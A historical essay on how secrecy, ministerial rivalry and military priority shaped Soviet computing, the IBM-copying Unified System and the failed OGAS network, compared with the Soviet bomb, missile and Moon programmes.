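Having the computers a year earlier would have made little difference to most Soviet scientists, because the bomb and missile programmes took nearly all the computing time. At least five of the seven STRELAs went to organisations doing military work. The first went in 1953 to Keldysh's Division of Applied Mathematics, which existed to do calculations for nuclear weapons and missiles. Others went to three new computing centres of the armed forces and to the bureau designing Moscow's missile defences.

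The Computation Centre of the Academy of Sciences opened in 1955 with a STRELA and a BESM. It was the only centre of the decade that was nominally civilian. Georgii Grechko, later a cosmonaut, worked on the BESM there. He remembered the bomb designers using it by day and the rocket designers by night, with perhaps five minutes for theoretical astronomy and half an hour for the chemical industry.

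In September 1955 the Academy appointed a commission to settle the quarrels over computer time. It recommended that at least 20% go to unclassified science, but the centre rarely did this. The commission's members were all leading defence researchers, and they often quietly divided the hours among themselves. Even they did not have enough, and in December Keldysh protested that his division had received only 140 hours for the month and needed at least 50 a week. Those 140 hours were nearly a tenth of what two machines running day and night could provide, and his division also had its own STRELA. The weekly lists of problems eventually went to Nikolai Bulganin, the head of the Soviet government, for approval.

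Gerovitch argues that silence about the machines and the need for a clearance kept civilian users out more effectively than the shortage of machine time or the campaign against cybernetics. Secrecy must have reduced the number of people who asked for time, since an economist or a chemist could hardly request it on a machine that officially did not exist, and would not have learned to program one just in case. In the long run, a country without users has little reason to build more computers.

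His own evidence suggests, however, that before 1956 military priority limited access to computers more than secrecy did. Keldysh had all the necessary clearances and sat on the commission that allocated computer time, but he still could not get the hours he needed. He wrote his protest two months after Darmstadt. By then any chemist who read *Pravda* could have learned that the BESM existed, but there was still no spare time on it.

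## How much of the duplication in later Soviet computing was due to secrecy?

By the end of 1970, Soviet factories had made about 6,000 digital computers in some 35 models, and a program written for one model would rarely run on another. Secrecy explains little of this duplication, because the people who designed and made the machines mostly knew about the rival ones and preferred their own. It played a larger part earlier, when two teams with little access to each other's work built the BESM and the STRELA. Secrecy did more harm to later Soviet computing in other ways. It kept Soviet engineers away from foreign colleagues, and officials who benefited from withholding figures did not want a computer network that would share them.

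### Thirty-five models

According to the CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971), the Soviet Union made about 5,200 computers between 1955 and 1969, and the United States made about 90,000. In 1970 they made 800 and 16,000 respectively. The CIA pieced together the Soviet figures from scattered production reports, known installations and factory capacities.

The estimates for single models are shaky. The CIA thought only 47 Minsk-32s existed by the end of 1970, but *Production of Computing Technology in USSR* (Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya, 2026) quotes a Soviet planning report that records 450 made in 1971 alone. The overall ratio is more reliable, because Mstislav Keldysh, by then president of the Academy of Sciences, gave the Soviet leaders nearly the same one. He told them that American output was 22 times larger and the American machines had 65 times the computing power.

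A secret decree of 30 December 1967 shows who was making what. *The Decree of the Council of Ministers of the USSR* (Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya, 2025) gives its production targets.

| Ministry | Target | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Radio Industry | 800 in 1970 | BESM-6; Ural-11, -14 and -16; M-220; Razdan-2 and -3; Minsk-22, -23 and -32; Nairi, Nairi-2 and -3 |
| Instrument-making | 2,223 in 1968–70 | Mir, Dnepr-2, Ruta-110, M-1000, M-2000, M-3000 |
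| Defence Industry | 125 in 1968–70 | BESM-4 |

Thirteen of these twenty models belonged to the Ministry of Radio Industry. Secrecy between ministries can't explain why one ministry had so many incompatible computers.

The BESM-6, from Sergei Lebedev's institute in Moscow, was the best of the machines. Until 1973, its processor was at least ten times as powerful as that of any other Soviet computer in serial production, according to *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979). It matched the American CDC 3600 but was much weaker than the CDC 6600 of 1963–64. Factories made only about 150 in twelve years, and slow memory, bad magnetic tape and unreliable printers kept even those from working at full speed.

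The smaller Soviet machines compared worse with American ones. The Mir-1 cost 50,000 rubles, and the CIA thought a $5,000 Hewlett-Packard calculator could do nearly the same job. The M-220, a transistor version of an older military computer, appeared only in late 1964, after American manufacturers had stopped making vacuum-tube computers. Goodman thought the M-220 and its predecessor might have reached 3,000 units in about fifteen years, whereas the CIA counted 200 by 1970. Even if Goodman was right, IBM made more than four times as many of its 1400 series between 1960 and 1963.

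### What incompatibility cost

Each type of computer has its own machine language, the set of basic instructions built into its circuits. From the mid-1950s American and West European programmers increasingly wrote in languages closer to English and algebra, and a program translated their work into machine language. A good translating program would have filled most of the memory of a typical Soviet computer. Until the early 1970s most Soviet programmers therefore wrote directly in machine language and had to rewrite their programs whenever they changed models.

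With 6,000 computers in 35 models, the average model had about 170 machines. If the owners of those 170 machines split the cost of a 100,000-ruble program equally, each machine's share would be nearly 600 rubles. By 1970 IBM had built more than 35,000 System/360 computers, which could mostly share programs. Split among all of them, the same program would cost about 3 rubles per machine. In practice nobody shared a program so widely, but the comparison shows why American companies could afford to write software that Soviet ones couldn't.

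Even two machines of the same model might not run the same program. Workers assembled the Ural-2 mostly by hand, and the CIA reported that no two of the 400 were exactly alike. Factories offered little service after delivery, so customers repaired their own computers and often changed the circuits. They also hoarded spare parts and hired their own engineers, but what an engineer knew about a Minsk was of limited use at an institute with a Ural. Training was just as poor. Manuals were short and full of mistakes, factories did not teach programming properly, and some new computers stood idle for months because nobody could program them. Secrecy had little to do with these problems.

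Incompatibility was also normal outside the Soviet Union at first. Before 1964, IBM sold several lines of computers that could not run each other's programs. It solved this problem with the System/360, which was upward-compatible. A program written for a small model would run unchanged on every larger one, so a growing business could buy a bigger computer without rewriting its software.

Soviet computer scientists had been asking for a family like this since at least 1959. Their first attempt was the Ural-11, -14 and -16, which Bashir Rameev, the STRELA's deputy designer, developed in Penza. Production began in 1965, but the machines were hard to program and poorly suited to keeping records. Goodman doubts that the factory made more than 1,000 of the three models combined.

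### Did the builders know about each other?

In 1966 the national economic plan called for a new family of compatible computers named Ryad, Russian for "row" or "series". V. K. Levin, the engineer who led its preliminary design, describes how the work began in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*. The government appointed Lebedev's institute to lead the work and invited any other organisation to join. The institute wrote a report of about fifty pages and then did little. Like its competitors, it was busy getting its existing machines into factories, and each designer thought his own approach could still be developed further.

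The factories weren't keen to work together either. The prospect caused "great tension" among the directors of the computer plants, because each was producing his own machine. Levin's computer, the VESNA, had gone to the Minsk plant for production, where the staff treated it as a foreign body. The Minsk designers wanted their own new line of small and medium machines, but the military, the state science committee and Moscow scientists objected.

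M. K. Sulim, the official in charge of the industry, then tried to merge the Moscow institutes that designed general-purpose computers into one research centre. They refused, and he could neither persuade nor force them. Levin, in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*, says that they feared dissolving in a "common pot" and that their influential customers wanted them to finish their current work.

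This was close to a direct test of whether secrecy caused the duplication. Once the government put the designers in the same meetings, they argued about whose machine should survive. If they had built separate machines only because they didn't know about each other, they should have started to cooperate at that point. Levin was defending his side of the dispute and may have made his rivals look more stubborn than they were, but there is no doubt that the designers refused to merge.

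Secrecy could still have helped start the duplication. Many of these designs dated from the 1950s, when the rules were stricter and outsiders could rarely inspect a competitor's machine. By 1966 each design had a factory, trained staff and programs that would be expensive to replace. But nobody has shown that open designs in 1955 would have led to a common standard, and greater openness in America hadn't produced one by then.

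The government knew about the clearest case of duplication. While the Ministry of Radio Industry prepared a family of computers modelled on the IBM System/360, the instrument-making ministry developed its M-2000 and M-3000, which also used the System/360's instructions. The 1967 decree mentioned both machines by name. The ministries had different purposes, since the M series was meant mainly for controlling industrial processes, but both wanted to use IBM's programs and could have shared much of the work. Goodman blames the M series' failure to achieve full compatibility on inexperience and inadequate circuits.

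### The decision to copy IBM

To catch up, officials considered putting all Soviet resources into an original design, acquiring the latest foreign machines and copying them, or buying licences that came with documents, equipment and programs. Licences looked cheapest and fastest. In January 1967 a commission under the mathematician A. A. Dorodnitsyn decided that the new family of computers should reproduce the structure of a foreign prototype exactly, so that it could run the prototype's programs.

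The best argument for adopting the design of IBM's System/360 was the software already written for it. IBM and its customers had spent several billion dollars and tens of thousands of working years on these programs. Levin writes that nobody in the Soviet Union was seriously attempting an original operating system, the software that manages a computer's memory, devices and other programs, on a comparable scale. RCA in America, ICL in Britain and Siemens in West Germany had also settled on similar designs, which suggested that the idea was sound. A common family of computers would also help the armies of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, work together.

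Lebedev was not convinced, and argued in comments he wrote for Levin in 1967 that large and small computers would solve quite different kinds of problem, so people would seldom need to move programs between them. He wanted powerful machines that users could reach over a network, and more small machines for everybody else. His argument made sense for physicists, who wrote their own programs, but it was a poor forecast for offices and factories, which mostly needed the same records and accounts in different quantities.

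Others doubted that exact compatibility was possible or preferred to improve on IBM's design. A copy would also be out of date by the time it was finished. The CIA predicted that a successful Soviet machine of 1975 would match one that American factories had mastered in 1964.

The decree of December 1967, often blamed for ending original Soviet computing, in fact planned a large expansion of domestic design and production. Bodrova and colleagues found this when they read the full text, which became available in 2025. The decree also provided foreign currency for equipment samples and ordered talks on licences for particular devices. *How IBM Won* (Bodrova and Kalinov, 2025) argues that leading scientists offered other options and that the authorities ignored them, partly because each department followed its own interests. Shilov, in *The Development of Computing in the USSR in Comparison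 with the USA*, thinks people who describe a "golden age" of Soviet computing, ended by copying, exaggerate achievements that were real and often prominent. The production figures support Shilov's view, since they show that the Soviet Union was already far behind when it chose to copy.

Officials kept arguing about which company to follow until 1969, when they settled on IBM. By then Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland had joined what was now called the Unified System. East Germany was already copying the System/360 and pressed for it. Talks with ICL and Siemens failed, partly because the Soviet government did not provide the foreign currency in time. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reports that a senior Academy official had leaked a decision to follow IBM about five years before the official date, so some leaders may have decided long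 before the debate ended.

### Bookshops and spies

The designers got much of what they needed from books. Soviet publishers had translated IBM's programming manuals and descriptions of the System/360, and Levin remembers seeing them in many ordinary bookshops. IBM had to supply documents and programs to thousands of customers around the world, so it couldn't keep them secret. This was one reason for choosing IBM, whose documentation was more complete than that of its European competitors.

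Several East European countries bought small and medium System/360s legally, with their software, and could take part in SHARE, the main IBM users' group. Soviet and East European specialists talked to Western ones at conferences and hired Western consultants. In 1970 the new Moscow research centre sent programmers to East Germany to work on an IBM machine, and the following year it got its own licensed, second-hand one.

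Espionage and smuggling also helped. Goodman cites a 1975 magazine report that a dealer, Peter Lorenz, had shipped IBM hardware to Russia, and he believed that covert efforts to obtain computer technology were more extensive by 1979 than ever before. A report published by the U.S. Congressional Research Service (1982) describes the Soviet acquisition of Western technology as a "national-level program" that had strengthened the Soviet military. Goodman, who left covert work outside his study, thought the information needed for the Unified System was not especially hard to get. He judged that Soviet efforts to obtain Western computer technology in the 1950s and 1960s, both open and secret, had little effect on Soviet computing as a whole.

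The Soviet side obtained a great deal, but the manuals explained how a System/360 behaved, not how to mass-produce one. In *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), Goodman and N. C. Davis call the family "effectively a reverse engineering" of IBM's. A year later, Goodman more carefully described it as a functional duplication. The Soviet machines obeyed the same instructions and ran the same programs, but their designers had to develop the circuits and manufacturing methods themselves. Goodman says this took them as long as it had taken IBM.

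He also thought that any serious American attempt to withhold the software would have hurt the United States more than the Soviet Union. IBM could hardly have sold the System/360 worldwide while keeping its manuals secret.

### What the copy achieved

The Unified System was late. In 1971 the Ministry of Radio Industry was supposed to make 20 of the first Soviet model but made five. In 1972 computers with integrated circuits made up only 2% of Soviet output. The first model cost one and a half times as much as the more powerful Minsk-32. The makers delivered six machines to the instrument-making ministry's organisations in 1972 without software, so the machines went unused that year.

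Bodrova and colleagues found the reasons in party files. The Ministry of Electronics Industry delivered the integrated circuits six to eight months late and could not supply the parts for the most powerful model. Money for the industry's expansion fell to little more than a third of what the government had promised, and planners abandoned six of the new factories. There were too few programmers, and most of the Soviet work on the operating system relied on material from East Germany. The allies duplicated one another's small computers, tape drives and disk drives, even though an international commission existed to coordinate them.

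Secrecy appears in these files too, though not as a cause of delay. In November 1971 A. S. Frolov, the director of the commission's coordinating centre, wrote to Leonid Brezhnev about the programme's troubles. Among other things, he doubted that it was wise to publish the new computers' specifications in a brochure at a Bulgarian trade fair, even though the computers were designed to behave like an American machine whose manuals were on sale in Soviet shops.

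The programme nevertheless improved Soviet computing a great deal. By 1979 the allies had several thousand Unified System computers in operation. Customers could finally get disk storage, printers with the Russian alphabet, and card readers that did not crush the cards. Publishers who had thought 10,000 copies a large printing for a programming book now printed 50,000 to 100,000, since far more readers had the same kind of machine. Goodman believed that the Soviet Union now produced more computer hardware than any country except the United States, but had more machines than it could properly support. One computer at an agricultural institute in Uzbekistan ran three hours a day instead of the expected fifteen because it kept overheating in a room without air conditioning.

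### The network that nobody built

Engineer Colonel Anatolii Kitov ran the Defence Ministry's first computing centre, which opened in 1954 and had one of the seven STRELAs. In 1959 he proposed to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, a "unified automated management system" that would link computers in large factories and government agencies. In an early draft summarised in P2P Foundation's *Why the Soviet Internet Failed*, the historian Benjamin Peters credits Kitov with what was apparently the first proposal anywhere for a national computer network for civilian use.

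Kitov then went further and suggested that the armed forces share their computers with civilian planners. The military had most of the good machines and did not need all of them all the time. The Defence Ministry rejected the plan, and Kitov lost his Party membership and then his post.

Kitov had explained his plan to the generals in detail, so they did not refuse it for lack of information. Secrecy made it easier for them to refuse, because sharing the machines would have meant letting civilian economists use centres that did classified work. But even without secrets, the military would have had a reason to refuse, because it would have given up computing time and got nothing in return.

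The next plan came from Viktor Glushkov, the director of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev. From 1962 he worked on a system, later known as OGAS, that would collect economic data from local computing points, process it at centres in the large cities and send the results to a main centre in Moscow. Planners would then be able to see what factories actually had and needed. A Times Higher Education review of Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation* calls the design multi-tiered and rigidly directed, almost the opposite of the flexible networks that Western engineers were developing.

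In recollections printed in Malinovsky's history, Glushkov says that a government commission removed the whole economic part of the 1964 draft and kept only the network. Because the removed pages were secret, officials burned them, and the institute had not been allowed to keep a copy. Glushkov believed that nobody could reconstruct them. This part of the work was lost because of secrecy, but only after the commission had read and rejected it.

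The agencies that would have had to build the network then passed responsibility for it among themselves. In 1966 the Central Statistical Administration and the radio industry issued a pilot project for a state network of computing centres, which Levin says contained no concrete plans for producing the computers. The 1967 decree required the Central Statistical Administration, the State Planning Committee and the state science committee to submit joint proposals within about six months. In 1970 the Politburo considered Glushkov's plan and approved a much weaker version. Glushkov claimed that the finance minister, Vasilii Garbuzov, had privately warned the head of the government, Aleksei Kosygin, that the Party would use the system to check how well Kosygin was managing the economy.

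Meanwhile, ministries and factories built their own management systems. These helped with payrolls, schedules and inventories, but they were hard to connect later because each ministry had chosen its own equipment and data formats.

### Gerovitch and Peters on the network

The two historians who have studied this failure most closely both blame politics more than technology, but in different ways.

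Slava Gerovitch emphasises the government's control over how computers were used. Supporters of cybernetics had promised great economic benefits since 1961, when they published *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism* in time for a party congress, as Gerovitch recounts in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*. They hoped that computers would make government more rational, but the government decided what to use them for, and officials wanted to strengthen their existing powers. *A lost cyber utopia* (2020) quotes his verdict that the reformers relied on "a technological tool whose uses the government itself defined".

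Peters (2016), in *How Not to Network a Nation*, puts more weight on competition. Although the economy was officially under central control, ministries and agencies fought for money and staff with few rules to restrain them. A national network required them to cooperate, and nobody could make them. Peters contrasts this with the United States, where a military agency paid universities and companies to work together on the ARPANET, the network from which the internet later developed.

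These explanations are mostly compatible, but they differ on what would have happened under a stronger leader. Peters's account implies that someone with authority over all the ministries could have got the network built, as the Military-Industrial Commission did with weapons, while Gerovitch's implies that the resulting network would have reinforced the old way of running the economy. The 1970 decision supports Peters slightly more, since officials stopped the full project before anyone could misuse it, though Garbuzov's warning, if he gave it, supports Gerovitch.

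Departmental secrecy matters here because the agencies wanted to protect it. Neither explanation depends on their being ignorant of each other's plans. Factories kept hidden reserves and made unofficial deals to get supplies, so their official figures were often wrong. Goodman asks whether a manager would dare put such dealings into a computer, where they could leave a trail for auditors. A ministry that gained from keeping its figures to itself had good reason to prefer its own system.

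Both historians may also underrate the limitations of the equipment. Soviet telephone lines were poor, and in 1973 many of the Unified System's devices for remote users weren't yet available. According to Levin, large installations got significant numbers of display terminals only in 1985–87. Combining the big machines with SM-4 minicomputers, which resembled the American PDP-11, worked better, but the research centre behind the Unified System showed no interest because the combination didn't follow IBM's pattern. With full political support, Glushkov might have linked some cities in the 1970s, but not the whole economy.

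### Secrecy against the other causes

Duplication alone can't explain the Soviet lag, because the United States had more of it. IBM competed with about half a dozen large American computer makers, and hundreds of smaller companies developed their own equipment. Several copied IBM's designs. But American customers could refuse to buy a bad computer, and a company without buyers had to improve or close. In the Soviet Union, a ministry could keep making an unpopular machine because planners assigned customers to it.

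Some Soviet duplication was useful. The allies kept older computers in production while they developed the Unified System, and this helped in 1971, when the Minsk factory delivered 450 Minsk-32s and the new family consisted of five machines. The BESM-6 gave its users something to compare the new computers with, and Levin admits that he and his colleagues had to think up a "new philosophy" to explain why theirs were better. In minicomputers, the M-6000 and M-7000 competed with the SM-4, and customers wanted all three. Having another machine available helped when one was late or poor, but nobody benefited from each machine needing its own programs.

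Output targets explain much of the bad quality. A factory's most important target was often the number of processors it made, while printers and disk drives mattered less and service hardly counted. In 1971 the industry exceeded its plan by 14.4% in value, partly by making extra small calculators for engineers, but missed its target for the computers the leadership wanted most. More openness would have made this easier to criticise, but managers would still have earned their bonuses the same way.

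The lack of pressure from users did as much damage. Ordinary customers could only complain, and newspapers printed their complaints, some of them very blunt, with little effect. The armed forces could insist on good service, but according to Goodman they did not press hard for better computers before the late 1960s. He thinks they could have had machines more powerful than the M-220 before 1964 if they had really wanted them. The military knew what its American counterpart was using, so this was a matter of priorities.

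Weak component manufacturing limited all Soviet designers. They could read about a good disk drive, but the country lacked the precision industry that made cash registers and typewriters in America, and its electronics factories could not mass-produce integrated circuits in the early 1970s. Western export controls made this worse. The CIA reported that the controls had kept the Soviet Union from buying equipment it "desperately needs" to make integrated circuits and precise circuit boards. However, *Selling the Russians the Rope?* describes criticism that the controls of the 1970s concentrated too much on products and too little on know-how. The controls also can't explain the late start with transistors, which had more to do with Soviet investment.

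The best evidence that secrecy did harm concerns contact with foreigners. Goodman describes Soviet computing in the 1950s and 1960s as semi-isolated. Specialists read Western journals, but the Soviet government rarely let them travel, and political restrictions kept the foreign technology that arrived from spreading inside the country. Many trained specialists seemed to be repeating work already done at home or abroad. East Germans and Hungarians also had central planning and faced Western export controls, but they met Western engineers more often. Goodman thought that, for their size, some of these countries may have been better at computing than the Soviet Union, and that contact was probably one of the main reasons. The comparison is imperfect because East Germany also inherited a strong precision industry, but it suggests that isolation harmed Soviet computing and that Soviet engineers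 most missed the practical advice that manuals leave out.

Military secrecy makes the answer somewhat uncertain. Much of the Soviet computer industry did classified work, so Western observers saw only part of it, and the civilian machines may have been worse than the classified ones. The classified machines were no help to civilian engineers who could not use them or learn from them. Nobody has counted how many of the solutions in those machines would have been useful in ordinary computers.

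Less secrecy would probably have helped most with software and repairs, because users of the same model could have exchanged programs and fixes. It would have done much less to reduce the number of models. In 1986, almost two decades after the Moscow institutes refused to merge, the government set up another state committee on computing. Its chairman, N. V. Gorshkov, said its main task was to "unify the efforts of the ministries and departments" (Wellman 1989, *A Chip in the Curtain*).

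## Why did the bomb and the rockets succeed under the same secrecy?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949 and hydrogen bombs in 1953 and 1955, and launched the first satellite in 1957. Their builders worked under tighter secrecy than most Soviet computer designers, yet did far better against the United States. This is the best evidence against the simple claim that secrecy slows research. But these programmes had rare advantages, including committees that could overrule any ministry and, for the first bomb, a stolen design. The secret Moon-landing and biological weapons programmes lacked some of these advantages and had disappointing results.

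### The Soviet and American dates

| | United States | Soviet Union | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reactor | December 1942 | December 1946 | 4 years behind |
| First atomic bomb | July 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years behind |
| First two-stage hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | November 1955 | 3 years behind |
| First full-range flight of an intercontinental missile | November 1958 | August 1957 | 15 months ahead |
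| First satellite | January 1958 | October 1957 | 4 months ahead |
| First person in orbit | February 1962 | April 1961 | 10 months ahead |

In a two-stage hydrogen bomb, an atomic explosion sets off a separate charge of fusion fuel. The Soviet bomb of August 1953 is not in the table because it combined layers of fission and fusion material in a single device. It yielded about 400 kilotons, while the American test of the previous November yielded about ten megatons, 25 times as much, though no aircraft could have carried the American device. The first Soviet two-stage bomb yielded 1.6 megatons.

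The United States and the Soviet Union each took about 32 months to get from a first reactor to a first bomb. The Soviet team had a stolen design, which should have made it faster, but it worked in a ruined country, which should have made it slower, so the equal times don't show how much secrecy held the work back. The Soviet project also fell behind its own schedule. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), the leading historian of the Soviet bomb explains that Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, first promised bombs for 1947. Lavrentii Beria, who ran the project, had to write to Stalin that they would be late.

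The Soviet atomic test in 1949 astonished the Americans partly because Soviet secrecy had worked. They had very little information about the bomb project in the late 1940s, according to Holloway (1996), and their estimates of when it would succeed differed widely.

### Problem Number One

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that put the bomb project under a special committee of nine people. Two of them were physicists, Kurchatov and Petr Kapitsa. A new directorate ran the mines and plants. The following January, Stalin told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense. Official papers called the bomb "Problem Number One".

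This arrangement removed the obstacle that had hurt the BESM, whose designers waited almost two years for memory tubes because a rival ministry controlled the supply. No ministry could make Beria wait like that, and he also had a representative in every nuclear plant. The Military-Industrial Commission's binding decisions later gave other weapons projects similar but weaker help. According to Alexander, the leading design bureau drafted each decision and specified the participants, their tasks, the funding and the timetable.

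By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the bomb. About 200,000 were mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany. More than 100,000 were looking for uranium or mining it in the Soviet Union, and over 200,000 worked in construction. Only about 100,000, or one in six, worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants that made the nuclear material. Secrecy hinders miners much less than physicists, so the rules probably did little harm to the work of most of these people.

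The bomb project was at first short of uranium, not ideas. In August 1945 the Soviet leaders did not know where to get enough of it. Earlier that year two physicists, Yulii Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, had found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Kurchatov estimated that the find saved a year in building the first reactor.

Kapitsa soon left the committee. He complained to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who could wave the baton but not read the score. Beria's poor grasp of the science mattered less than it might have, because Kurchatov kept control of scientific policy.

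The effect of fear is harder to assess. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, reviewing Holloway's book for The New York Review of Books in 1995, wrote that Stalin and Beria had a list of scientists to arrest if the tests failed. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that nobody had found such a list and that he did not believe it existed. He said the story still showed how the scientists saw their position.

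### What Kurchatov couldn't tell his colleagues

In July 1941 the MAUD committee of British physicists reported that about 25 pounds of enriched uranium would make a bomb. A Soviet agent in London got the report to Moscow by October, as the Germans approached the city. Beria suspected a trap, and nobody acted on it. When the government asked several scientists in 1942 whether to restart nuclear research, it did not tell them about the report. Kurchatov first read it around November, about thirteen months after it arrived, and wrote that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought.

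Two of them, Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich, had already reached a similar answer. They calculated that ten kilograms would be enough, working partly from an article that Peierls had published openly, but the German invasion stopped their research before they could print the result. The physicist Georgii Flerov later noticed that papers on nuclear physics had vanished from American journals, concluded that there must be a secret project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942.

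The most valuable intelligence came from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, who supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues where such information came from. He shared some of it with Khariton, who led the bomb's design. Others assumed that a second Soviet group was working on the same problems, or that Kurchatov had extraordinary scientific intuition, so they spent time working out things he already knew.

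But this probably didn't delay the bomb much. Peierls points out that Khariton's team had to check everything anyway, because Fuchs's description might have been wrong. These calculations also went on while others were making plutonium, which took longer. The production reactor started only in June 1948 and later had to shut down for repairs. There was enough plutonium for a bomb only about two months before the test, so if the designers had finished half a year earlier, they would have had to wait for it.

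Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American design because they were under pressure to work quickly. Hargittai reports that the scientists nicknamed their laboratory "Los Arzamas". But their own design, tested in 1951, was much lighter than the first bomb and nearly twice as powerful.

Restricting access to intelligence may even have helped the hydrogen bomb project. In 1948 Fuchs passed on a design that Edward Teller's group had discussed at Los Alamos two years earlier. The authorities showed it to a group under Zeldovich but not to a second group under Igor Tamm, which included Andrei Sakharov. According to Peierls, Tamm's group was assigned to check Zeldovich's calculations and concluded that the design would not work. Sakharov then thought of the layered bomb that the Soviet Union tested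 in 1953.

Tamm's group knew the older design only as a colleague's proposal. They might have found it harder to reject if they had known the Americans took it seriously. American calculations in 1950 also suggested that the design would fail, but the United States kept them secret, and some Soviet work on it continued until 1954.

American public statements affected Soviet decisions as much as American secrecy did. In the summer of 1949, physicists meeting at the weapons laboratory recommended going ahead with a hydrogen bomb, and Beria did nothing. At the end of January 1950 President Truman announced that the United States would build one, and within a month Stalin had signed the decrees. The American test of November 1952 made little impression in Moscow, where officials did not know its yield and weren't sure that it had involved fusion. They took much more notice in the spring of 1954,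 when Soviet aircraft collected debris from a new series of American tests. Soviet designers discovered the two-stage principle soon afterwards. American secrecy about the first test may therefore have extended the American lead by up to sixteen months.

Holloway (2017), in *Science, Technology, and Modernity*, describes a general Soviet bias behind such delays. The authorities distrusted original ideas and often refused to support them until someone could show that the West was doing similar work, so a secretive country with this habit does best when it has an open rival to follow.

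### Autonomy or money?

Holloway also argues that the bomb gave physicists an independence that other Soviet scholars lost. In August 1948 Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, won Stalin's public support, which badly damaged biology. Within months, officials were preparing a conference on physics, where philosophers and some physicists wanted a campaign against "groveling before the West". The authorities cancelled it a few days before it was due to start. Leading bomb physicists had apparently warned Beria that it would interfere with their work. Holloway finds this plausible but notes that no document confirms it. Better evidence comes from 1952, when nuclear scientists wrote to Beria to complain about an article attacking quantum mechanics.

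In *Stalin and the Bomb*, Holloway concludes that "the bomb saved a small island of intellectual autonomy". Vizgin (1999), in *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism*, also connects the physicists' defence of their subject with nuclear weapons.

This is mainly a claim about what the bomb did for physics. It explains the bomb's success only if autonomy also helped the physicists build it, and there is some evidence that it did. Lev Altshuler, a physicist at the weapons laboratory, openly defended genetics, and a Party group came to investigate him. Khariton told Beria that he needed Altshuler, and Beria left Altshuler alone. A personnel report complained that Khariton paid too much attention to professional qualifications and not enough to politics.

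Most importantly, Tamm's group could tell Zeldovich's that its design was wrong. Sergei Vavilov had warned Stalin that secrecy practically eliminated such criticism. The criticism survived in the bomb programme because several first-rate theorists had access to the secret work and the authorities had told them to check one another's work.

In *What Have We Learned About Science and Technology from the Russian Experience?* (1998), the American historian Loren Graham argues that money matters more to science than freedom does. Much of the physics for which Soviet scientists won Nobel Prizes dates from the 1930s, when Stalin's police were arresting their colleagues. Holloway thinks the Soviet Union may then have spent a larger share of its income on research than any other country. *Science as Co-Producer of Soviet Polity* (2020) quotes a 1936 letter from Kapitsa to the Danish physicist Niels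 Bohr. Kapitsa wrote that the state treated science like a favourite pet or a hot-house plant, giving it resources that the rest of society could hardly get. In the 1990s Russian scientists gained their freedom but lost most of their funding, and large numbers left research.

Graham's evidence shows that freedom can't replace money, but it is less convincing as evidence that money can replace freedom, since well-funded Soviet fields had very different results. Issues in Science and Technology's *Science in the New Russia* says that the Soviet system worked poorly where second-rate scientists were in charge, as they were in biology for much of the period. Graham's argument is also more about political freedom than secrecy. A physicist at Arzamas-16 had no say in how the country was run, but he could argue about physics with some of the best theorists in the world.

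### An oversized rocket

Stalin gave the rocket programme similar support. In May 1946 he created another special committee, under his deputy Georgii Malenkov, to run it. The first Soviet ballistic missile, which flew in 1948, was a copy of the German V-2. German engineers brought to the Soviet Union worked on a guarded island, mostly apart from their Soviet counterparts, and went home in the 1950s. They had little or no part in the R-7, the missile that launched Sputnik.

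The R-7's engines, guidance and launch equipment came from bureaus in different ministries, which would normally have caused a lot of trouble. Sergei Korolev, the chief designer, dealt with this through an informal council of six chief designers, who had met since the late 1940s and settled technical questions among themselves. The engineers under them still learned only what their own tasks required, but the council gave the people making the main decisions a view of the whole rocket.

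Sputnik's success was also partly due to a mistake. In late 1953 a minister asked Sakharov how much his next hydrogen bomb would weigh. Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that his answer determined the size of the R-7, and that the bomb he had in mind came to nothing. The rocket had to carry about five and a half tons. American designers expected lighter bombs and built a smaller missile, the Atlas. The R-7 was bigger than later warheads required, but its size made it excellent for launching spacecraft.

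The American government was also in less of a hurry. An army rocket could probably have put a small satellite into orbit in September 1956, but the government had given the job to a separate project, Vanguard, which used a less military rocket. The government had announced in July 1955 that it planned to launch a satellite, so Korolev knew roughly when he had to be ready. When his large scientific satellite fell behind schedule, he replaced it with a simple sphere weighing 84 kilograms.

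The Soviets led in satellites partly because they knew more about American plans than the Americans knew about theirs. Secrecy gave them that advantage, but that doesn't mean it made their engineers faster. Without secrecy, they might have built the R-7 sooner, or the Americans might have taken the race more seriously.

### Losing the race to the Moon

In May 1961, President Kennedy announced the American goal of landing on the Moon. The Soviet government did not commit to a landing until August 1964, and even then it divided the work. Korolev would land a cosmonaut, while his rival Vladimir Chelomei would send one around the Moon. Korolev's rocket, the N1, flew four times between February 1969 and November 1972 and failed every time. On the second attempt, on 3 July 1969, it fell back and wrecked the launch pad, 17 days before the Americans landed. The government stopped the work in 1974.

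The most damaging quarrel was between Korolev and Valentin Glushko, the country's leading designer of rocket engines. Glushko wanted propellants that ignite on contact with each other and can be stored at ordinary temperatures. Korolev considered them too poisonous for a rocket carrying people and wanted kerosene and liquid oxygen. The two men had known each other since the 1930s, both sat on the council of chief designers, and Nikita Khrushchev tried to reconcile them. Each understood the other's case, so more openness between them would not have resolved the dispute.

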